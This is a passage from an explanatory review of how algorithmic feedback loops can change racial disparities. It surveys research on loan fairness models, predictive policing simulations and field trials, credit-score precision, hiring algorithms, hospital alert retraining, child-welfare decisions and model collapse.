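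This explains much of the difference from *Dynamic fairness*, where an acceptance always raises the scores of the whole group. In the basic college model, only the person admitted benefits. The loop can therefore depend on segregated social networks, as in the work of Bowles, Loury and Sethi. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that people could benefit from knowing successful members of their group, but also that employers could prefer to hire from their own group, so the loop may also depend on discrimination.

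### The dispute over demographic parity

In *Dynamic fairness*, parity leads to equality with no long-term drawback. *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality* (Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2018) shows that parity can also prevent equality that would have come about without it, or make two groups equal by leaving both less qualified. Under other conditions, parity makes the groups equal and both better qualified.

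In their model, an institution accepts everyone who is qualified and nobody else unless a rule prevents it. To meet parity, it may have to turn away qualified members of the advantaged group or accept unqualified members of the disadvantaged group. It will accept the unqualified members if the disadvantaged group is small enough to keep the losses low, as in the loan example. The share of each group that is qualified in the next round depends on how people respond to these decisions.

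The response of unqualified people who get accepted is especially important. Suppose that in each round 80 per cent of qualified people stay qualified, and 40 per cent of unqualified people become qualified. Without a fairness rule, any gap between two groups shrinks by 60 per cent per round, until two-thirds of each group are qualified. Now suppose the institution achieves parity by accepting unqualified members of the disadvantaged group:

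- If acceptance gives them training, so that 80 per cent of them become qualified, the gap closes in one round.
- If acceptance removes their reason to learn, so that none of them become qualified, the gap shrinks by only 20 per cent per round. It can even grow if enough qualified members of the group let their skills lapse as well.

Paaßen and colleagues in effect assume that acceptance helps, because in their model it raises a group's average by the same amount whether or not the person accepted would succeed. Liu and colleagues assume that a loan harms people who are unlikely to repay it. Much of the disagreement about parity is therefore about whether, in a particular setting, someone who falls short of the standard gains or loses from being accepted. A job with training may well differ from a loan. The quota in French team chess, after which women's play improved, looks more like the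 job with training.

Outcomes without parity also depend on the model. In *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2019), people weigh the costs and benefits of becoming qualified. In one example, the outcome that treats both groups equally well is unstable, and the stable outcomes are less balanced. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) proves that under certain conditions, equal opportunity leads to a smaller long-run gap in qualifications than no fairness rule.

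According to a survey by Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, papers in this field typically model how people change in one setting, show that a biased policy is unfair over time, and suggest a fairer one. Because each model describes one setting, its results are hard to apply to another. Before imposing parity on a lender, a regulator would need to know how loans affect the people the lender now refuses.

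### Lenders that look further ahead

Some recent work treats the effect of decisions on people as a way to reduce inequality. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (*Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, 2024) show that a policymaker who can steer the population may be able to satisfy definitions of fairness that otherwise conflict. Jabbari and Wang (*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, 2026) find that fairness can be expensive in the short term even when two groups are almost identical, but that simple investment policies can eliminate long-term disparities at a low cost.

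Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, apply a similar idea to the loan model. A bank roughly breaks even on an applicant at its cutoff, but if she repays, her score rises and she becomes a more profitable customer next time. A bank that considers only today's applicants ignores this gain, so lending to slightly riskier people can benefit both the bank and the borrowers.

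They simulated this with the credit scores that Liu and colleagues used. The bank gave some weight, between 0 and 1, to lowering the refusal rate of the group it refused most often. When repayment added 75 points to a borrower's score, for every weight below about 0.19 there was a higher weight that was at least as good for both the bank and the worse-off group, and better for one of them. At a weight of 0.19, the cutoff for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the cutoff for white applicants stayed the same.

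The result was different when the bank tried to equalise the two groups' refusal rates. It could then reduce the gap by refusing more white applicants, and its losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight. In these simulations a refusal also lowered the applicant's score by 50 points, whereas Liu and colleagues assumed that it left the score unchanged. With that penalty, an applicant's expected score is higher after a loan than after a refusal if the chance of repayment is above 44 per cent, so the case for lending is much stronger. Valdrighi and colleagues follow the population for only one step, and their policies use different cutoffs for different groups, which the law may restrict.

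They also ran a simulation in which repayment added nothing to a borrower's score, default took away 150 points and refusal had no effect. When the bank lent to more Black applicants, their average chance of repaying a later loan fell, but by one common measure the bank's decisions became more accurate. That measure counts refusing someone who would have repaid as an error. After borrowers defaulted and their scores dropped, more of the bank's refusals were correct.

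## What have simulations and trials of predictive policing found?

Simulations of predictive policing have repeatedly produced feedback loops, but they differ on which neighbourhoods a loop would send patrols to. The main field studies were too short, or measured too little of the process, to establish whether a deployed system has had a feedback loop. Nearly all this research concerns programs that forecast where crime will happen, and most of it uses the formula behind PredPol.

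### Drug arrests in Oakland

PredPol divides a city into small squares and forecasts the crime in each from past records. The published formula comes from the study of earthquakes and their aftershocks:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the expected rate of crime in a square at time t, and μ is the square's long-run background rate. The sum runs over the crimes recorded there at earlier times tᵢ. Each crime raises the forecast by θω at first, and the effect fades at a rate set by ω. Police then patrol the squares with the highest forecasts. The formula does not include race, but it gives a crime that an officer happened to see the same weight as one that a victim reported.

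In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied this formula to Oakland police records of drug crime. Two mostly poor and non-white areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas elsewhere in the city, although health surveys suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across it. Over 2011, the program would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

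A feedback loop did not cause that twofold gap, because in this version the patrols added no crimes to the records. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac ran the program again and added 20 per cent to the crimes recorded in every square it targeted. Predicted crime in the targeted squares then exceeded predicted crime elsewhere by a growing margin.

Lum and Isaac chose the 20 per cent themselves, so the simulation shows what would happen if patrols uncovered extra crime, but not whether they do. Some critics also doubt the estimates of drug use. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum and Isaac both worked, replies in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the loop does not depend on those estimates, because even representative records would become unrepresentative once targeted patrols began adding to them. This is correct if the patrols do add to the records.

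Lum and Isaac's choice of drug crime is a more serious problem. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) notes that PredPol has said it does not use drug offences, traffic citations or arrests. Lum and Isaac also simulated a system that Oakland did not have, since its police had turned the technology down, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*.

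Records of drug crime depend unusually heavily on police decisions. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites research on New York, where arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police changed their strategy. The police learn of most other crimes from victims or witnesses. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) puts the share of reported crimes that come from these sources at around 80 per cent, and the share from police on the scene at about 6 per cent. With a mix like that, the urn model's error almost disappears, as long as the residents of both areas report the same share of crimes.

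### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

The share of crimes that residents report to the police often varies by area. Akpinar and her co-authors studied the consequences using a 2014 survey from Bogotá, Colombia, which asked people in 19 districts whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. The share of victims who had told the police ranged from 13 to 33 per cent across the districts.

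In the district of Usaquén, 18 per cent of residents had been victims of crime and 13 per cent of those had reported it, so the police heard from about 2.3 per cent of residents. In Kennedy, 13 per cent had been victims and 28 per cent of those had reported it, so the police heard from about 3.6 per cent. Police records would therefore make Kennedy look more dangerous, although a larger share of Usaquén's residents had been victims.

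Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime at the survey's rates, deleted the unreported crimes and fitted a model much like PredPol's to about four years of the remaining crimes. On each of 189 further days, the model picked 50 hot spots, the kilometre-wide squares with the highest forecasts. It picked only about a fifth of the actual number of hot spots in Usaquén and 26 per cent too many in Kennedy. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district where few victims reported crimes, a square needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy to be picked.

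The researchers then tried to correct the forecasts by dividing each one by its district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots closer to the true number in many districts, but the predicted hot spots were often in the wrong squares, because a district's average doesn't show which streets the unreported crimes happened on. To fix this, police would need a separate survey for each of hundreds of small areas, and in most cities they don't have reliable rates even for districts.

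This simulation contains no feedback loop, because the patrols change neither crime nor reporting. It shows that relying on victims' reports can misdirect patrols even without one. The researchers had no data on race, and the errors did not follow wealth. Usaquén, one of Bogotá's richest districts, and Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, both had below-average reporting rates.

American evidence on race and reporting is also mixed. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which victims reported 44 per cent of assaults by Black people on Black people, compared with 25 to 33 per cent for other racial combinations of offender and victim. But Isaac cites research estimating that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers there beat Frank Jude. If police conduct can deter that many calls, a system that uses only victims' reports could still have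 a feedback loop.

### Whether the data or the model makes the hot spots

Akpinar and colleagues got similar errors when they replaced their model with a simple moving average of past crime, which suggests that the errors came from the data. In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) argued instead that the bias comes from the theory of crime built into the model. PredPol's formula assumes that one crime makes another nearby more likely, as when a burglar returns to a street where he succeeded. Other theories trace crime to people's biology or social setting, in which case crime locations may be close to random.

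*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which Chapman's group ran PredPol on three sets of data: crimes scattered at random, the same with two hot spots added, and real crimes from Kent, England. Each day the simulated police went to the ten regions with the highest forecasts. After 48 days, all three had clearer hot spots, including the random data, which had none to begin with. When the researchers removed the feedback from the random data, no hot spots formed.

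Semsar and colleagues object that this experiment does not isolate the model's effect. Even if the model had ranked every region equally, only ten would have received police, and those ten would then have produced more records. Removing the feedback also changed the data, not the model. The objection seems right, but the experiment still suggests that hot spots can arise from evenly distributed data when police patrol only the top few regions and the results go back into the forecasts. Akpinar's simulation, by contrast, had uneven data and no feedback. The two groups were largely studying different errors, both of which a real police force could make.

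### Predictive and older methods in Baltimore

A city that gives up predictive policing still has to decide where to send its officers. Many forces already used hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with a lot of recent crime, but the crime records it relies on can contain the same distortions. Semsar and colleagues therefore compared PredPol with two simpler hot-spot maps made with kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth hill on the map at each recorded crime and adds the hills together. One map used the latest month of records, as hot-spot policing commonly does, and the other used a year or more, to match the amount of data PredPol used.

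The simulations began on 1 January 2019 and ran for 300 days, using real crimes from Baltimore's public records. On the first day, each method had the full record of earlier crimes. After that it learned only of crimes that the simulated police detected or residents reported. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a given crime there, so the chance that k officers would detect it was

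1 − 0.5^k

The researchers varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the share of crimes that residents reported (none or 40 per cent) and the crimes included (all types or only aggravated assault). They ran each of the eight combinations 20 times. With 40 per cent reporting, the loop arises because about 40 per cent of crimes would enter the records in a neighbourhood with no officers, compared with more than 90 per cent in one with three officers.

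PredPol detected the largest average share of crime in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest racial gap in six settings when the researchers compared each neighbourhood's share of police with its share of crime, and in five when they compared shares of police alone. The year-long map usually had the largest racial gap. The one-month map, which is closest to ordinary hot-spot policing, always spread officers most unevenly across neighbourhoods.

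These averages don't show how the results changed over time. By the last day, the year-long map was detecting the most crime in six of the eight settings. PredPol's patrols also became more uneven in every setting, as the table shows.

| Gap that grew over the 300 days | PredPol | One-month map | Year-long map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality among neighbourhoods | 8 of 8 settings | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
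| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Racial gap in police share | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol was fairer in the short term but amplified bias faster, and that a longer simulation might have reversed the ranking. Whether PredPol amplified bias faster depends on the measure. Inequality among neighbourhoods and the racial gap relative to crime usually changed fastest under PredPol, but the racial gap in police share changed fastest under the one-month map in five of the eight settings.

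The accuracy results depend partly on the detection formula, in which the first officer in a neighbourhood detects half the crime there but a fifth adds only about 3 percentage points. Any method that concentrates officers will therefore look inaccurate, and the researchers did find that the most uneven patrols tended to detect the least crime. They found no such relation between accuracy and the racial gap, so in these simulations narrowing the gap did not have to reduce the amount of crime detected.

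### Which neighbourhoods a loop favours

PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when Semsar and colleagues gave it only aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when they gave it all types of crime. With all types of crime, the places that most often got more than their share of police included mostly White Mount Vernon and Canton, but also mostly Black Sandtown-Winchester.

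Despite the drift, Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average than White neighbourhoods in most of the simulations. The racial gap narrowed where patrols moved from a group that had started with more police towards one that had started with less. The researchers warn that this improvement could be temporary, because if patrols kept moving in the same direction, the second group would end up with more police than the first.

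The simulations mostly support the claim that feedback reinforces whatever pattern the records contain. Whether this harms Black neighbourhoods depends partly on whether the records overrepresent crime there. Lum and Isaac estimated that they did for drug arrests in Oakland, but this need not be true of every crime in every city. Any racial disparity in the formula's predictions comes from the records, which depend on where people live, what they report, where officers have looked and which offences somebody decided to include.

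A police chief might choose to forecast only aggravated assault because it is more serious than theft. In the Baltimore simulations, that choice alone redirected PredPol's drift towards Black neighbourhoods.

Equal numbers of patrols would not necessarily do equal harm. Semsar and colleagues cite the legal scholar Michelle Alexander, who argues that police use aggressive tactics in Black neighbourhoods that would be politically disastrous in White ones. A shift of patrols towards White neighbourhoods might therefore harm residents less than the same shift towards Black neighbourhoods would.

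The simulation also treats Baltimore's crime records as complete and accurate. If past policing made those records overstate crime in Black neighbourhoods, a method that sends officers there in proportion to recorded crime will still count as fair. The simulation uses one crime-reporting rate for the whole city, which Akpinar and colleagues had shown to be a risky simplification, and assumes that patrols never deter crime. Real crime also varies by season, so part of a 300-day trend may be seasonal rather than a result of feedback. The direction of the drift in Baltimore is therefore less certain than the general finding that the direction can change with the data.

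### Algorithm days and analyst days in Los Angeles

The best-known field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm had chosen the boxes on randomly selected days, and a human analyst had chosen them on the others. The officers did not know which map they had.

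*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on algorithm days and analyst days. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests were about the same in two divisions and slightly lower on algorithm days in the third.

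On days when the algorithm chose the boxes, arrests inside them roughly doubled. Those boxes also had more crime, and the number of arrests per crime was no higher than in the boxes analysts chose. In one division it was clearly lower, at 8.5 per cent compared with 14.9 per cent.

Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, so they had a stake in the result, but the random assignment makes the comparison fairly convincing. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that arrest data can miss changes in stops and searches, and that their test does not show whether the arrests themselves were biased. If the algorithm and the analysts had both sent officers too often to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, arrests on algorithm days and analyst days would have looked alike.

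That possibility matters because policing without an algorithm is not a neutral baseline. *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (2026) reports that officers spend more time in Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods than in white ones, even after adjusting for violent crime and socioeconomic conditions.

The trial was also unsuited to detecting a long-run feedback loop. In Los Angeles, each division switched at random between algorithm days and analyst days, and both kinds of day presumably added to the same crime records. If Monday's patrols distorted those records, the distortion would have affected Tuesday's map whether it came from the algorithm or an analyst. Any loop would therefore have affected both kinds of day and cancelled out in the comparison. The trial also lasted only five and a half to eight months in each division.

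The algorithm in the trial learned from reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, so the extra arrests inside its boxes did not enter its forecasts as arrests. In a system that learned from arrests, they would have. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a force uses data on arrests or on offences that officers have discretion to pursue. In some places, patrols produce very few arrests. Akpinar and colleagues cite a trial in Pittsburgh in which 20,000 hot-spot patrols led to four arrests.

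### What patrols did to the records

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, came closer to measuring a feedback loop in a deployed system. She studied an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019, the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes from which PredPol chose its boxes. The software kept calculating boxes from the original list of crimes, but officers no longer received them. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers were told to patrol with similar boxes that they were not told to patrol.

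Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes in each shift, from an average of about 9. The study found no sign that the crime had moved to neighbouring boxes. Calls about gunshots rose by 0.5 to 0.6 per 1,000 boxes, an increase larger than their usual level in PredPol boxes. Recorded traffic incidents also rose, but that result is only marginally significant.

These effects push the forecasts in opposite directions. PredPol used calls about gunshots, so a patrol that led to more of these calls raised the box's next forecast, while a patrol that deterred a robbery lowered it. The fall in serious crime was several times larger than the rise in gunshot calls, so if PredPol counted every record equally, the patrols probably lowered the forecasts for the boxes they visited. The loop would then tend to move patrols to other places, the opposite of what happens in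 the urn model, where patrols only add records.

Akpinar and colleagues point out that a system with such a loop might mistakenly withdraw patrols from a neighbourhood because the patrols were preventing crime there. Deterrence is also hard to measure in small areas. A randomised trial in Philadelphia found less property crime where marked cars patrolled, but Ratcliffe and colleagues (2020) say the small grid squares made it hard to reach statistical significance.

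Jabri also found that with the patrols, arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, while those of Black people did not fall detectably. This difference between the groups was statistically significant when she included the surrounding boxes, but only marginally so without them. Arrests of Black people in traffic incidents appeared to rise. These findings are compatible with the Los Angeles result, because Jabri compared patrolled boxes with unpatrolled ones, whereas the trial compared two ways of choosing where to patrol. Extra patrols could widen racial disparities by the same amount whether their locations come from an algorithm or an analyst.

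Her paper measures only one part of the loop, the effect of patrols on crime records and arrests. She did not track whether the forecast boxes moved towards or away from Black neighbourhoods over the years. She also had no data on where officers went, so she inferred their presence from the instructions they received.

### Where police still use these systems

In a 2014 survey cited by Motherboard, 38 per cent of American police departments said they already used predictive policing, and 70 per cent expected to adopt it within two to five years. Milpitas and Richmond, both near Oakland, soon ended their dealings with PredPol, and *Infrastructure shortcuts*, a book chapter on police technology, notes that some other forces in the United States and Britain have stopped using such systems.

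It is unclear how many predictive policing systems are still in use. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists two deployed examples, PredPol (later renamed Geolitica) and a knife-crime prediction model at West Midlands Police in England, but this does not prove that either is still running. ResourceRouter, the patrol program that relies mainly on citizens' reports, was on sale in 2024.

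The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigated PredPol, reported that there had been few independent studies because predictive policing companies had not released their raw data. Its investigation found that PredPol often made far more forecasts for neighbourhoods that were not mostly white. This disparity in a deployed system could come from differences in crime, unequal reporting, old records or a feedback loop.

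## What has been observed in lending, hiring, health care, child welfare and generative models?

Researchers have measured parts of a feedback loop in lending, hiring and health care, but nobody appears to have followed a complete loop in a deployed system and measured how a racial disparity changed as a result. Researchers have studied the complete loop in generative models, the programs that produce text or pictures, but only in laboratory experiments.

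A complete demonstration needs evidence for four links:

- Output to action: people or organisations act differently because of the model's output.
- Action to new data: those actions change what the organisation later records.
- New data to retrained model: the organisation fits its model again on the changed records.
- Retrained model to changed disparity: the new model makes the racial gap larger or smaller than it would otherwise have been.

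The main study in each field got this far:

| Field | Output to action | Action to new data | New data to retrained model | Retrained model to changed disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage lending | Estimated from real loan decisions | Suggested | Not studied | Not studied |
| Hiring | Simulated | Real outcomes, but only for people the firm had interviewed | Simulated | Compared between algorithms, not over time |
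| Hospital alerts | Observed | Partly observed | Simulated | Not studied |
| Generative models | Laboratory | Laboratory | Laboratory | Laboratory |

House prices may offer the closest example to a full feedback loop in a deployed system. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) cites Malik's analysis of Zillow, a property website that publishes automatic estimates of home values. Malik found that the estimates amplified their own errors, and in particular that overestimates pushed prices up. The paper mentions no comparison between racial groups.

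A disparity that lasts through several retrainings is not enough to show a feedback loop. Suppose managers rate Black workers lower than white workers who do equally good work, and a company trains a hiring model on the ratings. The model will disadvantage Black applicants from the start, and each retraining on new ratings will reproduce the disparity. If the managers would have given the same ratings without the model, there is no loop, and the disparity comes from bias in the labels, the recorded outcomes that the model learns to predict.

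### Thin credit files

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit files of 50 million American consumers to records of property sales and mortgages. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default in different groups. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a score ranks a random person who later defaults as riskier than a random person who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

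Blattner and Nelson could not observe mortgage defaults among refused applicants, so they checked whether those applicants later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. The AUC, which measures how well a credit score separates people who default from those who don't, was 7 to 9 per cent lower for minority or low-income applicants than for others.

One possible reason is that the scoring formula suits the majority, whose records dominate the training data, and that the law prevents lenders from adjusting it by race. Blattner and Nelson tested this by fitting a separate model for each group and by giving the smaller groups more weight. Neither step reduced the gap much, even with advanced machine learning and hundreds of facts from each file. Differences in the files themselves (the number and kinds of loans, the length of the history and past defaults) explained about half the gap. Most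 of the remaining gap was among people who had never defaulted.

An imprecise score can cost a good borrower her loan even if it is right on average. Suppose the average applicant has a 12 per cent risk of default, the lender's cutoff is 10 per cent, and this applicant's score suggests a risk of 6 per cent. If she has a full file, the lender might give the score a weight of 0.8 and the average a weight of 0.2, which makes 7.2 per cent, and approve her. If her file is thin, it might give the score a weight of only 0.3. Her estimated risk is then 10.2 per cent, so the lender refuses her. (The same arithmetic makes bad risks look more ordinary. Imprecision therefore does most harm to good borrowers in groups whose average is on the wrong side of the cutoff.)

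Blattner and Nelson fitted a model of this kind to real mortgage decisions and found that the random error in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that in other applicants' scores. They calculated that equally precise scores would shrink the gap in approval rates by up to half.

Blattner and Nelson suggest that the problem may perpetuate itself, which they call "credit score hysteresis". People who get less credit now have thinner files later, which makes their later scores less precise. This would be a feature loop, and retraining would do little to break it, since even a model fitted to the group performed almost as badly. But they measured the effects of thin files and not the causes. Some people have short credit histories because they are young or prefer not to borrow.

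American banks lend more just before regulators examine their record of lending in local communities, so the date of an examination decides whether some borderline applicants get a loan. Blattner and Nelson used this to estimate how risky borderline borrowers are. Following those borrowers' credit files for several years might also help to show whether one extra loan makes the next score more accurate.

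### Exploration in hiring

The hypothetical lender that refused all first-time borrowers needed a reason to lend to some of them. For hiring, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built an algorithm designed to select some applicants it has little data on. Its task was to choose whom to interview, and they tested it on real applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a large American company.

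They compared two algorithms. An ordinary one estimated each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, and chose the applicants with the highest estimates. The exploring one ranked applicants by the most optimistic estimate that the data reasonably allowed:

score = estimated chance of being hired + a bonus that grows with the uncertainty

The lender's estimate of 15 per cent for first-time borrowers rested on only 20 loans, so its standard error is about 8 percentage points. An optimistic lender subtracts one standard error as a bonus, which lowers the estimate to 7 per cent. For experienced borrowers, with 1,000 loans, the same calculation lowers the estimate from 8 per cent to about 7.1 per cent. Both adjusted estimates are below the 10 per cent cutoff, so the lender makes loans to first-time borrowers and finds out whether they really are riskier. The bonus shrinks as their records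 accumulate.

Li and colleagues updated both algorithms with the outcomes of the applicants each had chosen.

| Who chose the applicants | Black and Hispanic share of those chosen | Share of those chosen whom the firm would hire (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

The firm had never interviewed many of the people the algorithms chose, so the hiring rates in the last column are estimated by inverse-probability weighting, which infers their outcomes from interviewed applicants with similar résumés. The estimates would be misleading if recruiters could spot good candidates in ways the data do not capture. The firm had assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could do this, the applicants selected by strict recruiters should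 have done better in interviews than those selected by lenient ones, but they did not.

When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring algorithm, it still chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did. Its estimated hiring rate was five points below the ordinary algorithm's, but a firm relying on its recruiters would gain from using either algorithm.

These results are good evidence that a firm can look beyond the groups it knows without hiring worse people, but weaker evidence of a feedback loop. The fall from 9.4 to 4.2 per cent compares an algorithm with recruiters, not with its own earlier versions, and the ordinary algorithm might have chosen few Black and Hispanic applicants from the start. The bonus also raises their share immediately, before the interviews provide any new information. And both algorithms could learn only about applicants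 whom the recruiters had interviewed, so choosing anyone else gave them no new data.

The labels are a separate problem, because the algorithms learned to predict the firm's own hiring decisions. If interviewers had favoured white candidates, both algorithms would have learned to do so too. Li and colleagues found that, for a small number of people who were hired, the algorithms' scores seemed to predict job ratings and promotions better than a model that imitated the recruiters. This is reassuring about those hired, but it cannot show whether interviewers turned away good candidates.

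### When an alert changes the record

A correct warning from a hospital's model can corrupt the model's own training data. If the model warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and staff prevent it, the hospital records a patient who did not deteriorate, and the warning looks like a false alarm. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that replacing a risk score that already guides treatment leads to miscalibration, where predicted risks no longer match the true ones.

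The best evidence from a working system concerns CHARTwatch, which St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used since October 2020 to warn staff about patients on its medical wards. The hospital wanted to know whether retraining the system would be safe. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) followed 100 consecutive alerts, surveyed the clinicians and read the patients' charts. The clinicians had expected 36 alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34, and their agreement was associated with what they did next.

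Colacci and colleagues then simulated retraining under different assumptions about how often an alert saves a patient. In the version closest to what they had seen on the wards, this happened about one time in ten. Each retraining lowered the AUC by less than 2 per cent, but the losses added up. Leaving out patients who had triggered an alert and then come to no harm helped somewhat. However, this also removes patients whose alerts were false alarms, so a hospital that relied on it might end up with a model that overestimates risk.

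They did not compare racial groups, and the effect on a disparity would be hard to guess. Suppose that 20 per cent of flagged patients in each of two groups would die without extra treatment. Staff respond quickly to alerts about group A and save half of the patients who would have died, but they save only a tenth in group B. The new records show death rates of 10 and 18 per cent. A model retrained on these records will rate group A as safer and raise fewer alerts about it, so group A may lose some of its better care. When acting on a prediction prevents the predicted outcome, as when police patrols deter crime, the feedback can counteract the original disparity.

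A wrong prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), by Adam, Chang and colleagues, gives an example in which a model wrongly suggests that a patient in intensive care is dying. Her doctors move her to palliative care, where she dies, so the prediction appears correct in the hospital's records.

Adam and colleagues (2022) simulated what would follow if this happened repeatedly, using 31,000 cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of American hospital records. They trained a model on data from 1996 to 1998 to predict which patients would die within 48 hours. Each year, they recorded as dead every survivor whom the model had wrongly flagged, then updated the model on the altered data.

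The model got worse at predicting real deaths, although it could seem stable or even improved when the researchers tested it against the corrupted records. How fast it declined depended on the cutoff. The cutoff that maximised a standard accuracy score falsely flagged 19 per cent of survivors, and one that falsely flagged only 9 per cent gave better predictions in most years after 2002. Simple models also held up better when false alarms were common than complex ones, which can fit the false records more closely.

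Adam and colleagues call this a worst case because they assumed that every false alarm killed the patient. Real doctors would overrule many false alarms, as the Toronto clinicians presumably did with some of the 34 alerts they disagreed with. The simulation measured accuracy for all patients together, so it does not show whether one group would suffer more than another.

Falling accuracy is a poor guide to whether such a system is doing harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes models that stay accurate after deployment but still harm patients, for instance because doctors withhold treatment from those predicted to do badly. It also finds that a loss of accuracy can be a sign of benefit, as one would expect if staff were preventing the predicted deaths.

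### Retraining without a loop

Retraining can also change a disparity when the model's outputs have no effect on the data. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) trained a model on glucose readings from 496 American children and young people with type 1 diabetes to predict the weeks in which a patient would have more than three long episodes of very high blood sugar (*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*). They sorted the patients into six groups by date and retrained the model as each new group arrived. Nobody acted on the predictions, so there could be no feedback.

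Retraining the model only on the newest group of patients widened the gaps between kinds of patient, both in how often it predicted a bad week and in how many of the real bad weeks it caught. The gaps were smaller and steadier when the model was trained on all the earlier patients. An unusual mix of patients in any one period seems a more likely explanation than the amount of data, because a random sample of earlier patients, no bigger than one group, worked about as well as all of them.

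The comparisons were by sex, age, and the carer's education and income, not by race. Still, the finding suggests that when a racial gap widens after retraining, the cause may be that the organisation discarded its older records, which is much easier to fix than a feedback loop. Discarding old records also made the error grow faster in the urn model of policing, but there the cause was the loop.

### Two sets of human decisions in child welfare

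Racial disparities can also build up across a series of decisions made entirely by people. In Michigan, someone who suspects child abuse or neglect calls a hotline. A screener decides whether to open an investigation, and if so, an investigator decides whether to place the child in foster care.

In *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (2024), Baron, Doyle and colleagues used more than 200,000 such allegations to compare Black and white children who were equally likely to suffer maltreatment if they stayed at home. Bohren and colleagues call this likelihood the reference qualification. Selective observation makes it hard to measure, since nobody can see what would have happened at home to a child who was removed. But the agency assigned screeners and investigators to cases more or less at random, so the cases of investigators who seldom remove children show what happens at home to nearly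 all kinds of children, including those whom a stricter colleague would have removed.

Calls about Black children were 55 per cent more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children at the same risk. Screeners accounted for up to 19 per cent of this disparity and investigators for the rest, so a study of investigators alone would have missed the screeners' share.

It is less clear which children the disparity harms. The disparity was concentrated among children who really were at risk, so Baron and colleagues suggest that the agency may be failing white children by leaving them in dangerous homes.

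The disparity here passes in one direction, from the screener to the investigator, like the one-way spillover in McMillon's model. Baron and colleagues did not examine whether an investigation makes a family more likely to come to the agency's attention again, which would complete a feedback loop. Unlike most of the studies of algorithms, their study observes real decisions at two connected stages and has a credible way to compare equally qualified people.

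Their companion paper, *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (2024), examines what would happen if algorithmic recommendations guided placements. Baron and colleagues found that earlier discrimination by screeners meaningfully affects policies that use these recommendations to remove the whole disparity. An algorithm at the investigation stage covers only the children whom screeners have passed on, so treating those children equally will not make the whole process equal. They also found that the race investigators recorded differed from self-reported race for 8 to 9 per cent of Black and white children, and that these errors hid about 24 per cent of the disparity in placements.

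### Models trained on other models' output

Generative models learn from text and pictures that developers largely collect from the internet, and more and more of that material is synthetic data, the output of earlier generative models. If each new model learns only from the output of the one before it, rare things gradually disappear from what the models produce. This is known as model collapse, and it could plausibly remove minority groups from the output.

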